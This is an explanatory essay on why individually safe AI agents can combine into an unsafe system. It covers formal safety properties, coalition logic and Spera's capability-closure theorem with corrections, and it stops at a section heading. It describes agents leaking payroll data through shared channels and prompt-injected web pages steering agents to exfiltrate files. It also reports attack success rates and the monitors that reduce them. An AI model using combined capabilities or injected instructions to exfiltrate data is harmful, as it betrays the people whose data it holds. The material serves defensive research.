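# Why safety properties may fail to compose when individually safe AI agents are combined

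## What it means for safety to carry over from parts to whole

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that does tasks by taking actions such as opening files, running code or sending messages. Suppose a firm runs two of them. The payroll agent can read the salary files but cannot contact anyone outside the firm. The mail agent can send email to any address but cannot open the salary files. The forbidden goal, meaning the one outcome the firm wants to rule out, is payroll data leaving the firm.

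When tested alone, the payroll agent cannot leak anything, whatever instructions it gets, because it has no way to send data outside the firm. The mail agent also passes, because it has no access to confidential data. The firm then gives both agents a shared folder. The payroll agent saves a salary summary there for the finance director, and the mail agent, whose job includes sending the week's documents to an outside accountant, attaches everything in the folder. This leaks the salary data. Both test results are still correct, but neither test covered the two agents sharing a folder.

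The general question is whether a system is safe if every part of it is safe. Computer scientists faced it in the 1970s, when they began proving properties of programs with several processes running at once, and engineers faced it after accidents. The answer depends on what "safe" means and how the parts are combined, so both need definitions.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the definition of a property that this area of computer science relies on. A run of a program is an infinite sequence of states, each produced from the one before by a single step. (If the program stops, its last state repeats forever.) A property is a set of acceptable runs, and a program has the property if every run it can produce is in that set. A composition operator is any rule that combines two systems $A$ and $B$ into a system $A \otimes B$. A property composes under that operator if $A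 \otimes B$ has it whenever $A$ and $B$ both do. Because this definition depends on the operator, any claim that a property composes must specify which operator is meant.

### Four ways of putting agents together

Pooling merges the agents' capabilities, meaning everything they can do or access, into one set. If one agent has the right both to read salary files and to send email, it can reach the forbidden goal. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) uses this operator in its formal study of what agents can reach once they combine their capabilities.

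Agents connected in parallel keep their own capabilities and run side by side, sharing a folder, a database or a message channel. The outcome depends on what they share, so the office would have no leak without the shared folder.

Chaining feeds one agent's output to the next as input. For example, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents built from language models, proposes three separately certified layers. They cover intent and policy compliance, the state of the environment, and whether the action is dynamically feasible. Each layer gives a probabilistic guarantee, which the next layer assumes. The chain rule of probability then gives a bound for the whole. If each layer holds with probability 0.99 given that the earlier ones held, all three hold with probability 0.99³, or about 0.97. The whole still has a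 guarantee, but it gets weaker with each added layer.

An agent delegates when it hands another agent a task, along with whatever authority the task needs. The payroll agent cannot email the accountant, but it may be able to ask the mail agent to do so. If the mail agent accepts such requests, the payroll agent gains a capability that is not on its own list of permissions.

### Safety as "something bad never happens"

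In ordinary use, safety is about harm. Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents at MIT, uses the word this way in *Engineering a Safer World* (2016), where she defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss.

Computer scientists use the word differently. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided what one might want to prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider later made the first idea exact. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a run $\sigma$, and $\beta$ for any continuation. Then $P$ is a safety property if

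$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\forall \beta : \; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

$P$ is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. "Payroll data never leaves the firm" is a safety property because, if someone emails the data out, the mail log shows when it leaked and no later event can take the email back. "Every employee's complaint eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, because at any given moment the answer could still come.

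The formal and everyday meanings of "safety" only partly overlap. "The program never stops with a wrong answer" is a safety property in the formal sense even if a wrong answer would hurt nobody. A fire alarm that never rings violates a liveness property rather than a safety property, though people may die as a result. An agent can also satisfy a formal safety property, such as "payroll data never leaves the firm", by doing nothing.

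### The sense in which safety properties do compose

Formal safety properties, however, carry over very well under one natural kind of composition. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, describes each component by a formula that is true of exactly the runs the component permits. A run records the state of everything, including the parts of the world that the component does not control. Combining components then means joining their formulas with "and", so the whole permits a run only if every component permits it.

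If every run that $A$ permits satisfies $P_A$, and every run that $B$ permits satisfies $P_B$, then every run that both permit satisfies both properties. Composition only removes runs, and a property that held in all of them still holds in those that remain. The conjunction of two safety properties is also a safety property.

Lamport's example is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, written as two components. One component controls the number $a$ and subtracts $b$ from it whenever $a$ is larger. The other controls $b$ and subtracts $a$ from it whenever $b$ is larger. Starting from 12 and 8, $a$ drops to 4, then $b$ drops to 4, and both components stop with the answer, 4. The first component has the property that $a$ changes only when it is larger than $b$, the second has the property that $b$ changes only when it is larger than $a$, and the full algorithm has both properties.

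The argument holds only if composition can restrict what components do but never add to it. Each component's description must already cover everything that component might do in any environment. Pooling violates this condition because an agent with two sets of capabilities has runs that neither original agent had. Delegation can also violate it if the mail agent was never tested on requests from the payroll agent.

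### Three gaps

Even where composition only restricts, failure can get in by three routes.

The first is a goal gap, meaning that what the firm cares about may not follow from the properties of the parts. "The payroll agent never sends outside email" and "the mail agent never opens the salary files" both carry over to the combined office and remain true on the day of the leak, but even together they don't imply that payroll data stays inside. Sometimes the goal can't be divided neatly among the parts. For example, mutual exclusion requires that two processes never occupy a critical section, such as the code that updates a shared record, at the same moment. Lamport points out that one cannot write this requirement as a set of conditions each of which only one process can violate. Either process may enter, and the violation occurs only when both are inside, so somebody has to prove the system-level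 goal as a separate step.

An assumption gap opens when someone checks a part assuming that its surroundings behave in a certain way, and another part then behaves differently. Euclid's algorithm also illustrates this. When the whole algorithm runs, $a$ never increases, but the component that owns $a$ does not guarantee this by itself. The property depends on $b$ staying positive, which the other component happens to ensure by subtracting $a$ from $b$ only when $b$ is larger. If a different partner sets $b$ to −3 when $a$ is 5, subtracting $b$ raises $a$ to 8, even though the component that owns $a$ has not changed and still follows its description exactly.

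Lamport's 1977 method already included a check for this. His example is a producer that puts messages into a buffer and a consumer that takes them out. One first verifies each process by itself, attaching to every point in it a statement that should be true when the process gets there. But a statement may be true when the consumer arrives and become false a moment later, after the producer takes a step. In the second stage, one therefore proves that no step of either process can falsify a statement the other relies on. This proof works for one producer and one consumer, but it may fail if there is a second consumer. The first consumer could see one message waiting, the second could take it, and the first would then try to take a message from an empty buffer.

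The assumption gap can sometimes be closed by letting each part assume that the other behaves well. This looks circular, but it can be sound for safety properties, if neither part can break its guarantee until the other has broken one. It proves nothing for liveness properties. Lamport's 2025 book illustrates both cases with two components that each start at 0 and keep copying the other's value. Staying at 0 is a safety property. Each component stays at 0 provided the other does, and both do stay there because neither can change first. Eventually reaching 1 is a liveness property. Each component would reach 1 provided the other did, but both stay at 0 forever.

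The remaining route is a comparison gap. So far, we have judged each run on its own, but some properties people want from a system can be judged only by comparing runs. Suppose the payroll agent's files show whether layoffs are coming, and the mail agent sends a newsletter on either Monday or Tuesday. When the agents are unconnected, all four combinations can occur, and an outsider who gets the newsletter on Monday learns nothing about layoffs. If connecting the agents makes the newsletter go out on Monday exactly when layoffs are coming, only two of the original four combinations remain. No payroll file leaves the firm in either, but the outsider can now tell from the day the newsletter arrives whether layoffs are coming.

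"The outsider cannot tell" is a property of the whole set of runs, because for every run with layoffs there must be one without layoffs that looks the same from outside. Removing runs broke this property, though it can never break a property that each run satisfies on its own. Noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe, is also a property of the whole set.

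### Two meanings of "incapable"

People who certify an agent often say that it is incapable of some harm, which can mean two things that are no longer equivalent once there are several agents. It can mean that no sequence of steps leads to the harm, as with the payroll agent, which cannot leak by itself. It can also mean that the agent has no choice that guarantees the harm whatever the others do.

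Coalition Logic, which Marc Pauly developed in the early 2000s, describes what groups of agents can guarantee. A coalition is any group of agents, whether or not they intend to cooperate. The formula $\langle C \rangle \varphi$ means that coalition $C$ has a joint action that brings about $\varphi$ no matter what everyone outside $C$ does. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) gives the negation of this formula its own operator and works out the laws it obeys. A coalition is unable to ensure $\varphi$ if, for every joint action it could take, the other agents have some response that prevents $\varphi$.

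Wang's central counterexample is a one-step game. Two agents each simultaneously choose action $a$ or action $b$, and the outcome in question occurs only if both choose $a$. In the office, $a$ could mean "save the summary in the shared folder" for the payroll agent and "attach whatever is in the folder" for the mail agent.

| | Mail agent plays $a$ | Mail agent plays $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll agent plays $a$ | leak | no leak |
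| Payroll agent plays $b$ | no leak | no leak |

Neither the payroll agent nor the mail agent can ensure a leak alone, since the other may play $b$, but together they can ensure one by both playing $a$. So even if coalitions $C$ and $D$ are each unable to ensure an outcome, we cannot infer that they are unable to ensure it together. If they cannot ensure it together, however, neither can do so alone. When two coalitions have no members in common and each can ensure a different outcome, their union can ensure both.

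Wang shows that the new operator adds no expressive power to Coalition Logic, and the counterexample fits in a table with four cells. It still shows how weak the guarantee sense of "incapable" is. If each agent independently plays $a$ half the time, a leak happens in one round out of four on average, even though neither agent can ensure a leak. For this reason, Wang warns against reading inability as "a complete safety guarantee". The two meanings coincide only for the group of all agents. In the one-step game, that group is unable to ensure an outcome exactly when no combination of actions produces it, so showing that the whole group cannot ensure a leak rules leaks out, while showing it for each agent separately does not.

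An agent that is unable to force an outcome may still be able to prevent it, or it may be unable to do either. In the game above, each agent can block the leak by playing $b$. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and neither can force or prevent a match. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, calls this second position full inability and suggests that a contained AI system should be in it with respect to critical safety variables, since a system that can block a breach might use that power as leverage. This looks like the wrong goal for the payroll leak, because when each agent holds a veto, making either one refuse reliably is enough to prevent the harm. Under full inability, no single agent's good conduct can guarantee that the harm is prevented.

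The logic applies only partly to real agents because it covers a single simultaneous move and does not represent what the agents know. Even if a coalition can ensure a leak, its members might not find the right pair of actions, or look for it.

### Safety as a property of systems

Leveson reached a similar conclusion by studying accidents rather than by using formal logic. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she writes, "Safety is a system property, not a component property." The book distinguishes accidents in which some component fails from component interaction accidents, in which every component may meet its requirements but their interaction still causes an accident.

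Its leading example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft launched in January 1999. Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the software had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the craft might tip over. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent, which engineers knew about and regarded as normal. Nobody knows for certain what caused the crash. According to Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, the most likely scenario is that the software treated those signals as a landing and shut down the engines when the sensor data became active at a height of 40 metres, so the lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

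The conclusion that nothing failed depends on measuring failure against written requirements, and it is a little less clear-cut than the book suggests. Leveson records that the software was required to protect against premature touchdown signals, but the requirements didn't describe the signals that the unfolding legs would produce. One could fairly call the software a defective component for that reason. Still, this is a hardware example of the assumption gap, because the missing fact was about the legs, and testing the software against its requirements would not have revealed it.

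Leveson's slogan and Lamport's conjunction can both be right, because Leveson's slogan is about accidents and Lamport's conjunction is about formal safety properties. Components have such properties, and the properties survive composition when composition only restricts behavior. Whether an accident happens also depends on what else is in the system. A system built from unreliable parts can also be safe, if its designers have arranged for it to fail into a harmless state.

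*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the sociologist Charles Perrow went too far in claiming that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and affect one another quickly. The only engineering remedy Perrow considered was redundancy, which adds complexity of its own. Designers can also separate the parts, which often makes a system simpler. The designers of air traffic control did this by dividing the airspace into sectors and flight phases, strictly limiting how one controller hands an aircraft to the next, and leaving enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake before it matters. Other researchers had cited air traffic control as evidence against Perrow, since it is complex and tightly linked but has very few accidents. The paper responds that it seems to support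 his argument instead, because its safety comes from deliberately keeping the parts from interacting. The office equivalent would be to remove the shared folder, or to have a person approve whatever passes through it.

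## The proof that two safe agents can reach a forbidden goal together

Designers who want to keep dangerous parts from interacting first need to know which combinations are dangerous. *Safety is Non-Compositional*, which Cosimo Spera published in March 2026, presents a small mathematical model for identifying them. In the model, an agent is a list of capabilities, and agents combine by pooling their lists. Spera's main theorem is that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden goal together even when neither can reach it alone. The proof uses only three capabilities and one rule. It is correct, but several of the paper's other theorems are wrong, and its data do not measure safety.

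### Capabilities, rules and closure

The model starts with a finite set $V$ of capabilities, such as reading the salary files or sending outside email. A rule is a pair $(S, T)$, meaning that whoever has every capability in $S$ also gets every capability in $T$. A rule with one input is an ordinary arrow from one capability to another. A conjunctive rule has several inputs and applies only when all of them are present. Mathematicians call this kind of rule a hyperedge, and a network of such rules a hypergraph.

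The closure of a set $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, is everything reachable from $A$ by applying the rules until nothing new appears. One computes it in rounds:

$$C_0 = A, \qquad C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \{v : v \in T \text{ for some rule } (S,T) \text{ with } S \subseteq C_i\}.$$

Each round either adds a capability or ends the process, so at most $|V|$ rounds add capabilities. No round removes a capability, so the model is monotone, meaning that if $A \subseteq B$, then $\mathrm{cl}(A) \subseteq \mathrm{cl}(B)$, and adding capabilities never makes a reachable one unreachable.

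The designer then chooses a set $F$ of forbidden goals. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains no member of $F$, and Spera calls the collection of all safe sets the safe region. Because the model is monotone, every subset of a safe set is safe, so taking capabilities away from a safe agent cannot make it unsafe.

Merging two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe set. Spera's counterexample has capabilities $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, where $f$ is forbidden, and one rule, $(\{u_1, u_2\}, \{f\})$. An agent with only $u_1$ cannot use the rule, so $\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}$, and likewise $\mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}$. Each agent is therefore safe alone, but together they can reach $f$, since $\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$.

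If we include the shared folder, we need two rules to describe the payroll office. The first is that the payroll agent can read the salary files and write to the folder. The second is that the mail agent can read the folder and send outside email.

- Reading the salary files and writing to the folder together yield a salary summary in the folder.
- A salary summary in the folder, reading the folder and sending outside email together yield payroll data outside the firm, which is forbidden.

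| Starting set | First round adds | Second round adds | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll agent | salary summary in the folder | nothing | yes |
| Mail agent | nothing | nothing | yes |
| Both agents | salary summary in the folder | payroll data outside the firm | no |

A summary in a folder is a state of the office more than an ability, but the model treats the two alike.

The version with only $u_1$ and $u_2$ has no folder and assumes that each agent can use the other's capabilities. That is reasonable for tools installed in a single agent. For separate agents, the modeler has to write the channels between them into the rules, or the closure will include leaks that no channel could carry.

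### When every pair is safe

Suppose the firm now encrypts the salary file. One agent can fetch the encrypted file, a second holds the key, and a third can send email outside the firm. Under a single rule with three inputs, the file, the key and outside email are together enough to send readable payroll data outside the firm.

No pair's closure contains the forbidden goal. The agents with the file and the key can read the salaries but can't send them to an outsider. The agents with the file and email can send an outsider the file but not the key needed to open it, and those with the key and email can send the key but not the file. Only all three agents together can reach the goal, so a tester who checked every agent and every pair would find no problem.

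Rules with two inputs can produce the same pattern. Suppose the file and the key together yield readable salaries, and readable salaries and outside email together yield the leak. All three pairs of agents are still safe, but the three agents together leak. In general, if the forbidden goal requires one capability from each of $k$ agents, every group of $k-1$ agents is safe and the full group is not. So testing every group up to a fixed size can miss a larger unsafe group, whatever size is chosen.

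One three-way combination that matters in practice is untrusted text, private data and a way to send information out. A malicious web page may contain instructions for an agent to send private files to a stranger, but the agent can follow them only if it has both the files and a way to send them. *Unsafe Only in Combination* treats the risk of this combination as superadditive, meaning greater than the sum of the risks of its parts.

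In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues looked for such cases in running software. They studied single agents whose harness (the memory, prompts, skills and tools around the language model) keeps updating itself. For each set of three updates, they ran all eight combinations, from no updates to all three. They kept the set only if the seven smaller combinations were safe and the agent could still do its task. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with a simulated bank, 15 of the 138 remaining sets became unsafe when all three updates were active. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 3 of 578 did. A similar test across three benchmarks found 43 failures among 1,411 eligible pairs of updates.

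Their illustration of a pair closely resembles Spera's counterexample. One update adds Bob to a group of authorized people, and another adds a bank account to the things that group may use. Bob can use the account only after both updates. Nobody designed the updates in the experiments to cause harm. The experiments show that irreducible triples occur. But they combined updates to one agent, and the failure rate for triples was about twenty times higher on one benchmark than on the other, so they are a poor guide to how often such triples would occur among several deployed agents.

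### The exact condition for safe sets to combine

The failure cannot occur if every rule has a single input. Every capability in the closure of $A \cup B$ is then either already in $A \cup B$ or at the end of a chain of rules that starts from one capability in that set. The starting capability belongs to $A$ or $B$, so the agent that has it could follow the whole chain alone. Therefore $\mathrm{cl}(A \cup B) = \mathrm{cl}(A) \cup \mathrm{cl}(B)$. Spera states this equation for agents whose closures do not overlap, but the argument also works when they do.

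A conjunctive rule is therefore necessary for the failure but not sufficient, although *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), a follow-up from the same month, asserts that "any system with conjunctive rules will exhibit non-compositional safety". A rule that lets an agent schedule meetings if it can both read the calendar and book rooms does no damage if nobody has forbidden meetings. A rule by which $u_1$ and $u_2$ together yield $f$ also makes no difference if $u_1$ already yields $f$ by itself, because then no safe agent has $u_1$.

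A set of capabilities is a minimal unsafe set if it reaches a forbidden goal but no longer does when any one capability is removed. Assuming that an agent with no capabilities is safe, the union of two safe sets is always safe if and only if every minimal unsafe set contains exactly one capability. This result has a short derivation, which is not Spera's.

Suppose first that some minimal unsafe set $M$ has two or more members. Pick one member $m$ and split $M$ into $\{m\}$ and the rest. Both parts are proper subsets of $M$, so they are safe because $M$ is minimal. Their union is $M$, which is unsafe.

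Now suppose that every minimal unsafe set has one member, and let $A$ and $B$ be safe. If $A \cup B$ were unsafe, we could remove members one at a time until a minimal unsafe set $\{m\}$ remained. But $m$ belongs to $A$ or $B$, so at least one of them would be unsafe, which contradicts the assumption that both are safe.

Testing agents one at a time is enough for every combination exactly when the designer can express the danger as a list of single capabilities that no agent may have. The payroll office does not meet this condition. One of its minimal unsafe sets is the four capabilities that the two agents started with. Another is a summary already in the folder, access to the folder and outside email. Only the leak is a minimal unsafe set with one member.

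The derivation uses only one fact about rules and closures, that every subset of a safe set is safe. It therefore applies to any definition of safety under which removing capabilities never makes a safe set unsafe.

### Checking a particular coalition

An office may break the general condition and still be safe, because its agents happen not to have a dangerous combination between them. Spera's coalition criterion covers this case. Let agents with capability sets $A_1, \dots, A_n$ each be safe. The coalition is unsafe if and only if

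$$M \subseteq A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_n \quad \text{for some minimal unsafe set } M.$$

The members of $M$ may be spread across any number of agents. Spera proposes computing all the minimal unsafe sets once, in advance, and comparing each new coalition with the list. The criterion is correct, but a designer who only needs to know whether a coalition is safe can compute the closure of its pooled capabilities directly.

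Spera's closure algorithm does this quickly by giving each rule a counter, which starts at the number of inputs the rule needs. The algorithm takes one available capability at a time from a queue and lowers the counter of every rule that needs it. When a counter reaches zero, the rule's outputs become available and join the queue.

In the payroll office, the first rule's counter starts at 2 and the second's at 3. Reading the salary files and writing to the folder lower the first counter to 0, which adds the salary summary to the queue. Reading the folder and sending outside email lower the second counter to 1. When the algorithm takes the summary from the queue, the second counter reaches 0 and the leak becomes reachable. For the mail agent alone, the second counter stops at 1, so one more capability, a summary in the folder, would be enough for a leak.

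The algorithm adds each capability to the queue at most once and lowers each rule's counter at most once per input. With $n$ capabilities, $m$ rules and at most $k$ inputs per rule, the running time is $O(n + mk)$, so it grows in proportion to the size of the model. A designer can rerun this check whenever an agent joins. To decide which capabilities to keep apart, the designer can use the list of minimal unsafe sets instead. Access-control designers have long faced the same problem.

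### Theorems that fail

Spera builds further results on these foundations, and four of them are wrong as stated. The second version of the paper still contains the errors. The corrections follow from Spera's own definitions, not from a published critique, so readers may want to check them. None of the errors affects the main theorem, the coalition criterion or the closure algorithm.

The first error is about diminishing returns. Let $g(B) = |\mathrm{cl}(A \cup B)| - |\mathrm{cl}(A)|$ be the number of extra capabilities that become reachable when we add $B$ to $A$. Spera claims that $g$ is submodular, which means that adding a capability to a set never gains more than adding it to a subset of that set. The paper's own counterexample refutes this. Starting from nothing, adding $u_1$ or $u_2$ alone gains 1, but adding both gains 3, because $f$ becomes reachable too. So adding $u_2$ gains 1 on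 its own and 2 once $u_1$ is present. The proof relies on the size of a closure having diminishing returns in every closure system. This holds when every rule has one input, but then combining agents causes no trouble.

The failure of this theorem also invalidates a guarantee about greedy search, which repeatedly picks the capability that adds the most. Spera concludes that greedy search always achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63 percent, of the best gain possible with the same number of picks. Suppose that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together unlock 100 further capabilities, while each of two unrelated capabilities unlocks one. With two picks, greedy search takes the two unrelated capabilities and gains 4, counting the picks themselves, while picking $u_1$ and $u_2$ would gain 102. An auditor who ranked capabilities by what each adds alone would put $u_1$ and $u_2$ near the bottom.

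Given the rules and the forbidden goals, a fast algorithm can decide whether a set $B$ is a minimal unsafe set, although Spera states that this problem is coNP-complete. The algorithm computes the closure of $B$ and checks that it contains a forbidden goal. Then, for each member, it checks that the closure of $B$ without that member contains no forbidden goal. A set with ten members takes eleven closure computations, each of them fast. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for any of them. This problem can be coNP-complete only if P equals NP, which almost no computer scientist believes.

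The mistake seems to come from Spera's comparison with a problem about minimal transversals. A minimal transversal is a set that touches every edge of a hypergraph but no longer does if any member is removed. Recognizing one is also easy using the same method of dropping one member at a time. The follow-up paper repeats the coNP claim and describes it as strengthened.

Some related problems do take a lot of computation, such as listing all the minimal unsafe sets. Suppose a harmful process has $k$ steps, all of them necessary, and each step has its own two interchangeable tools. Each way of choosing one tool per step is a minimal unsafe set, so there are at least $2^k$ of them. With 20 steps and 40 tools, that is over a million sets, even though the rules fit on a page. Spera's plan to compute the list in advance is computationally demanding because the list can be so long.

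The smallest unsafe set among the capabilities that some agents already have is also hard to compute. If each capability completes several parts of a job and the harm needs every part, then finding the fewest capabilities that are enough to cause the harm is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard.

Detecting whether a set of capabilities has any emergent ones, meaning capabilities that are reachable with conjunctive rules but not by single-input rules alone, is easier than Spera claims. Spera says the problem is P-complete, which would mean that it has a fast algorithm but probably cannot be sped up much by running many processors in parallel. But an algorithm can first follow all the single-input rules, which is ordinary graph search and parallelizes well. Something emerges if and only if some conjunctive rule then has all its inputs and would add something new. Deciding whether one particular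 forbidden goal is reachable is P-complete. Spera uses P-completeness to explain why audits of separate components are insufficient, but they are insufficient because safe sets can have unsafe unions, however easy or hard the computation is.

The last error affects what Spera calls the safe audit surface, a map of what an agent could safely acquire next. Part of this map, the near-miss frontier, contains each capability that is the only missing input of some rule and would not unlock anything forbidden if added. The "first-step lemma" states that every capability an agent can safely add and cannot already reach lies on this frontier. This fails whenever the relevant rule lacks two inputs. In the encrypted payroll example, an agent that has only the file can safely acquire the key, but the key is not on the frontier because the rule also lacks outside email.

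Spera's proof of the lemma assumes that the closure can grow only if a rule fires, but adding a capability always enlarges the closure by that capability itself. The proof that the safe audit surface is a complete map relies on this lemma. The map also lists the capabilities with the largest individual gains, but this list has a fixed length, so it can't always include everything the rest of the map misses. With ten unrelated capabilities, no rules and a list of three, the map leaves out seven capabilities that the agent could safely add. The map is the paper's main constructive result, but an auditor should not treat it as complete.

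### What the data measure

Spera reports that 42.6 percent of 900 recorded tool-use trajectories contain at least one conjunctive dependency. A trajectory is the sequence of steps an agent took on a task, and a dependency is conjunctive if a step needed the results of several other steps together. The trajectories come from two public benchmarks. The rate was 47.4 percent on ToolBench, where an automatic rule inferred the dependencies, and 36.5 percent on TaskBench, which supplies its own dependency labels. Two human annotators labeled a tenth of the ToolBench sample and agreed well with each other. The second version of the paper still lists replications on two more benchmarks, AgentBench and Gorilla, as "pending".

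This is evidence about how tasks are structured. An agent that looks up a flight and a hotel and then adds up the cost has a harmless conjunctive dependency. The figure suggests that a model limited to single-input rules would misdescribe many ordinary tasks, but the share of conjunctive dependencies that are harmful is unknown. The trajectories also don't come from agents that were certified separately and then combined.

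Spera also measured planning errors by running a simple workflow planner on trajectories whose steps finished at different times. The planner started a conjunctive step before all the inputs were ready in 38.2 percent of cases. A planner built on the hypergraph never did, but Spera acknowledges that this follows from the planner's definition and that the experiment only checks the implementation.

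The follow-up paper describes the same numbers differently. It attributes the 900 sessions to a telecommunications deployment with 12 capabilities, whereas the first paper attributes them to the public benchmarks. It also describes each planning error as two safe sets whose union reaches a forbidden goal, but the first paper defines these errors differently. Until Spera resolves the discrepancy, the 38.2 percent should not count as a rate of safety failures. Spera works at Minerva CQ, which makes AI for customer service, and has filed a provisional patent application related to the work. This is another reason to want the replications from an independent team.

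Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring how often dangerous combinations arise in *When Safe Skills Collide*. They adopted Spera's framework but regard the theorem as an existence proof that cannot predict frequency. They studied 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry of add-ons that give an agent new instructions and tools. A scanner recorded which of eight capabilities each skill had, such as reading files or sending data over a network. The team then defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, and 651 skills contained none of them. The scanner flagged 22.25 percent of the 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills because the two skills together completed a forbidden combination.

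Most of these flags were false alarms. The team drew 200 cases, each a flagged pair matched with one forbidden combination, and a person checked them all with help from two language models. After weighting for how common each combination was, they estimated that 18.2 percent were real risks, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 27.4 percent. That is roughly 4 percent of all pairs, if a pair that matches several forbidden combinations is either a real risk for all of them or for none. The sample is small for the combination that affects the estimate most. Reading files plus sending data accounts for 43 percent of the weight, but only 20 of its cases were audited, and 2 of those were real. Even so, a few percent of 211,575 pairs would still be thousands of risky pairs that a scan of one skill at a time cannot detect.

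### How much of this is new

The model's rules, which have the form "if $p_1$ and $p_2$, then $q$", are known in logic and computer science as Horn clauses, and there is a standard procedure for computing everything that follows from a set of them. Petri nets, which Carl Adam Petri introduced in 1962 to describe processes that run side by side, also have steps that can happen only when all their inputs are present. Those steps generally use up their inputs, so finding out which states a Petri net can reach requires a search. Spera's capabilities are never used up, which makes the problem much simpler.

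Spera makes the link to Horn clauses exact in the follow-up paper, using Datalog, a database language built on rules of this kind. Each capability $v$ becomes a statement $\mathsf{has}(v)$, and each capability rule becomes a Datalog rule:

$$\mathsf{has}(u_1) \wedge \mathsf{has}(u_2) \Rightarrow \mathsf{has}(f).$$

An agent's starting capabilities become the facts in the database. Running the program derives exactly the statements for the capabilities in the closure, because both computations add the same items in the same rounds. The translation also works in reverse, from any Datalog program without variables to a set of capability rules, and it preserves the minimal unsafe sets. In Datalog terms, the non-compositionality theorem means that $q$ can follow from $p_1$ and $p_2$ together without following from either one alone.

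Put that way, the theorem looks too elementary to need a paper. Spera replies that a tiny counterexample is a strength, because it shows that more careful testing of components cannot remove the problem. As for the follow-up, Spera concedes that the resemblance to Horn clauses is classical, but says that the exact equivalence and the use of methods from database research are new. One such method updates only the affected conclusions when someone adds or removes a rule.

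That method is useful, but Spera's proof that it can save a lot of work has a gap. In the proof's example, a full recomputation is supposed to have to evaluate $n$ capabilities that the agents cannot yet reach, but the agents can already reach all of them. A different example would probably fix the proof.

The reply about simplicity is fair, since a short proof can settle a question, and the counterexample refutes an inference that anyone who certifies agents one at a time relies on. But the reply does not support the paper's description of itself as the "first formal proof" of its kind, unless that description is limited to capabilities and conjunctive rules. Computer security researchers had already proved in the 1980s that a different safety property can fail when secure systems are connected. Spera's main contribution is a clear vocabulary for agents, which is what Wang and colleagues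 use the paper for.

### What a monotone model leaves out

Spera limits the Datalog equivalence to capabilities that nobody can revoke, rules that always work, and effects that do not depend on context, but real agents violate all three assumptions.

An agent may refuse to carry out a harmful act even when it has every capability the act requires. Wang and colleagues found that the installed skills determine what an agent could do, while the underlying language model determines whether it does it. Given the same request and skills, some models complied and others refused. The closure therefore describes the worst case, in which agents never refuse. If a forbidden goal lies outside the closure and the list of rules is complete, the office is safe even in that case. The formal model doesn't give the probability that agents will reach a goal inside the closure.

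The list of rules is seldom complete. In the earlier example, where the day a newsletter is sent reveals whether layoffs are coming, the closure would miss the leak unless somebody had included the timing of newsletters. Lists of capabilities are also unreliable. When Wang and colleagues had a language model relabel 50 skills, its agreement with the scanner's labels was only slightly better than chance. Their human audit measured false alarms, but it sampled only flagged pairs, so it could not show how many dangerous pairs the scanner had missed.

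A monotone model also cannot represent an agent that makes the others safer. Suppose the firm adds a reviewer that deletes salary data from the shared folder before the mail agent reads it. This makes the office safer, but in the model the reviewer only enlarges the pooled set, and the larger closure still contains the leak. The designer has to build a separate set of rules for the office with a reviewer. A version of the second rule that applied only without a reviewer would not be monotone, because adding the reviewer would stop it from applying, and Spera's analysis shows that the framework cannot express such conditions.

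This matters because the most promising remedies work by blocking or removing things. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that records which updates are influencing an agent's next action. If those updates might interact, the monitor checks the action before it takes effect. It reduced pairwise failures from 22 to 2 out of 157 on AgentDojo, and from 19 to 1 out of 1,243 on Agent Security Bench, while checking only 20 to 34 percent of actions. Checking every action left one failure on AgentDojo and none on the other benchmarks, but added 80 to 140 seconds per task, compared with 20 to 33 for the monitor.

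Other designs restrict or change how agents use tools. *Unsafe Only in Combination* describes a system that represents dangerous combinations as weighted hyperedges and changes an unsafe tool call as little as needed to make it safe. Across three benchmarks, the system reduced the attack success rate from 27 percent to about 1 percent. *ChainCaps* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent's permissions can only shrink as it passes results from one tool to the next, whereas in Spera's model the set of capabilities can only grow. Without the scheme, attacks on five leading models succeeded 25 to 68 percent of the time on 82 tasks chosen to provoke composition failures. In one comparison on Claude Sonnet 4, the scheme blocked 58.9 percent of traces, while an alternative blocked 16.7 percent. The scheme's strongest results required accurate descriptions of what each tool can do, and some failures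 remained when agents ran shell commands, whose effects are hard to describe in advance.

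## Permissions that are harmless only when kept apart

Operating-system designers faced the problem of combined permissions in the 1970s, when many users shared one computer and each needed access to some files but not others. An administrator could look up who had access to a file, but it was harder to tell who might get access later, because users could pass their permissions on. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) formalized this question in *Protection in Operating Systems* and proved that no general method can answer it.

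### The access matrix

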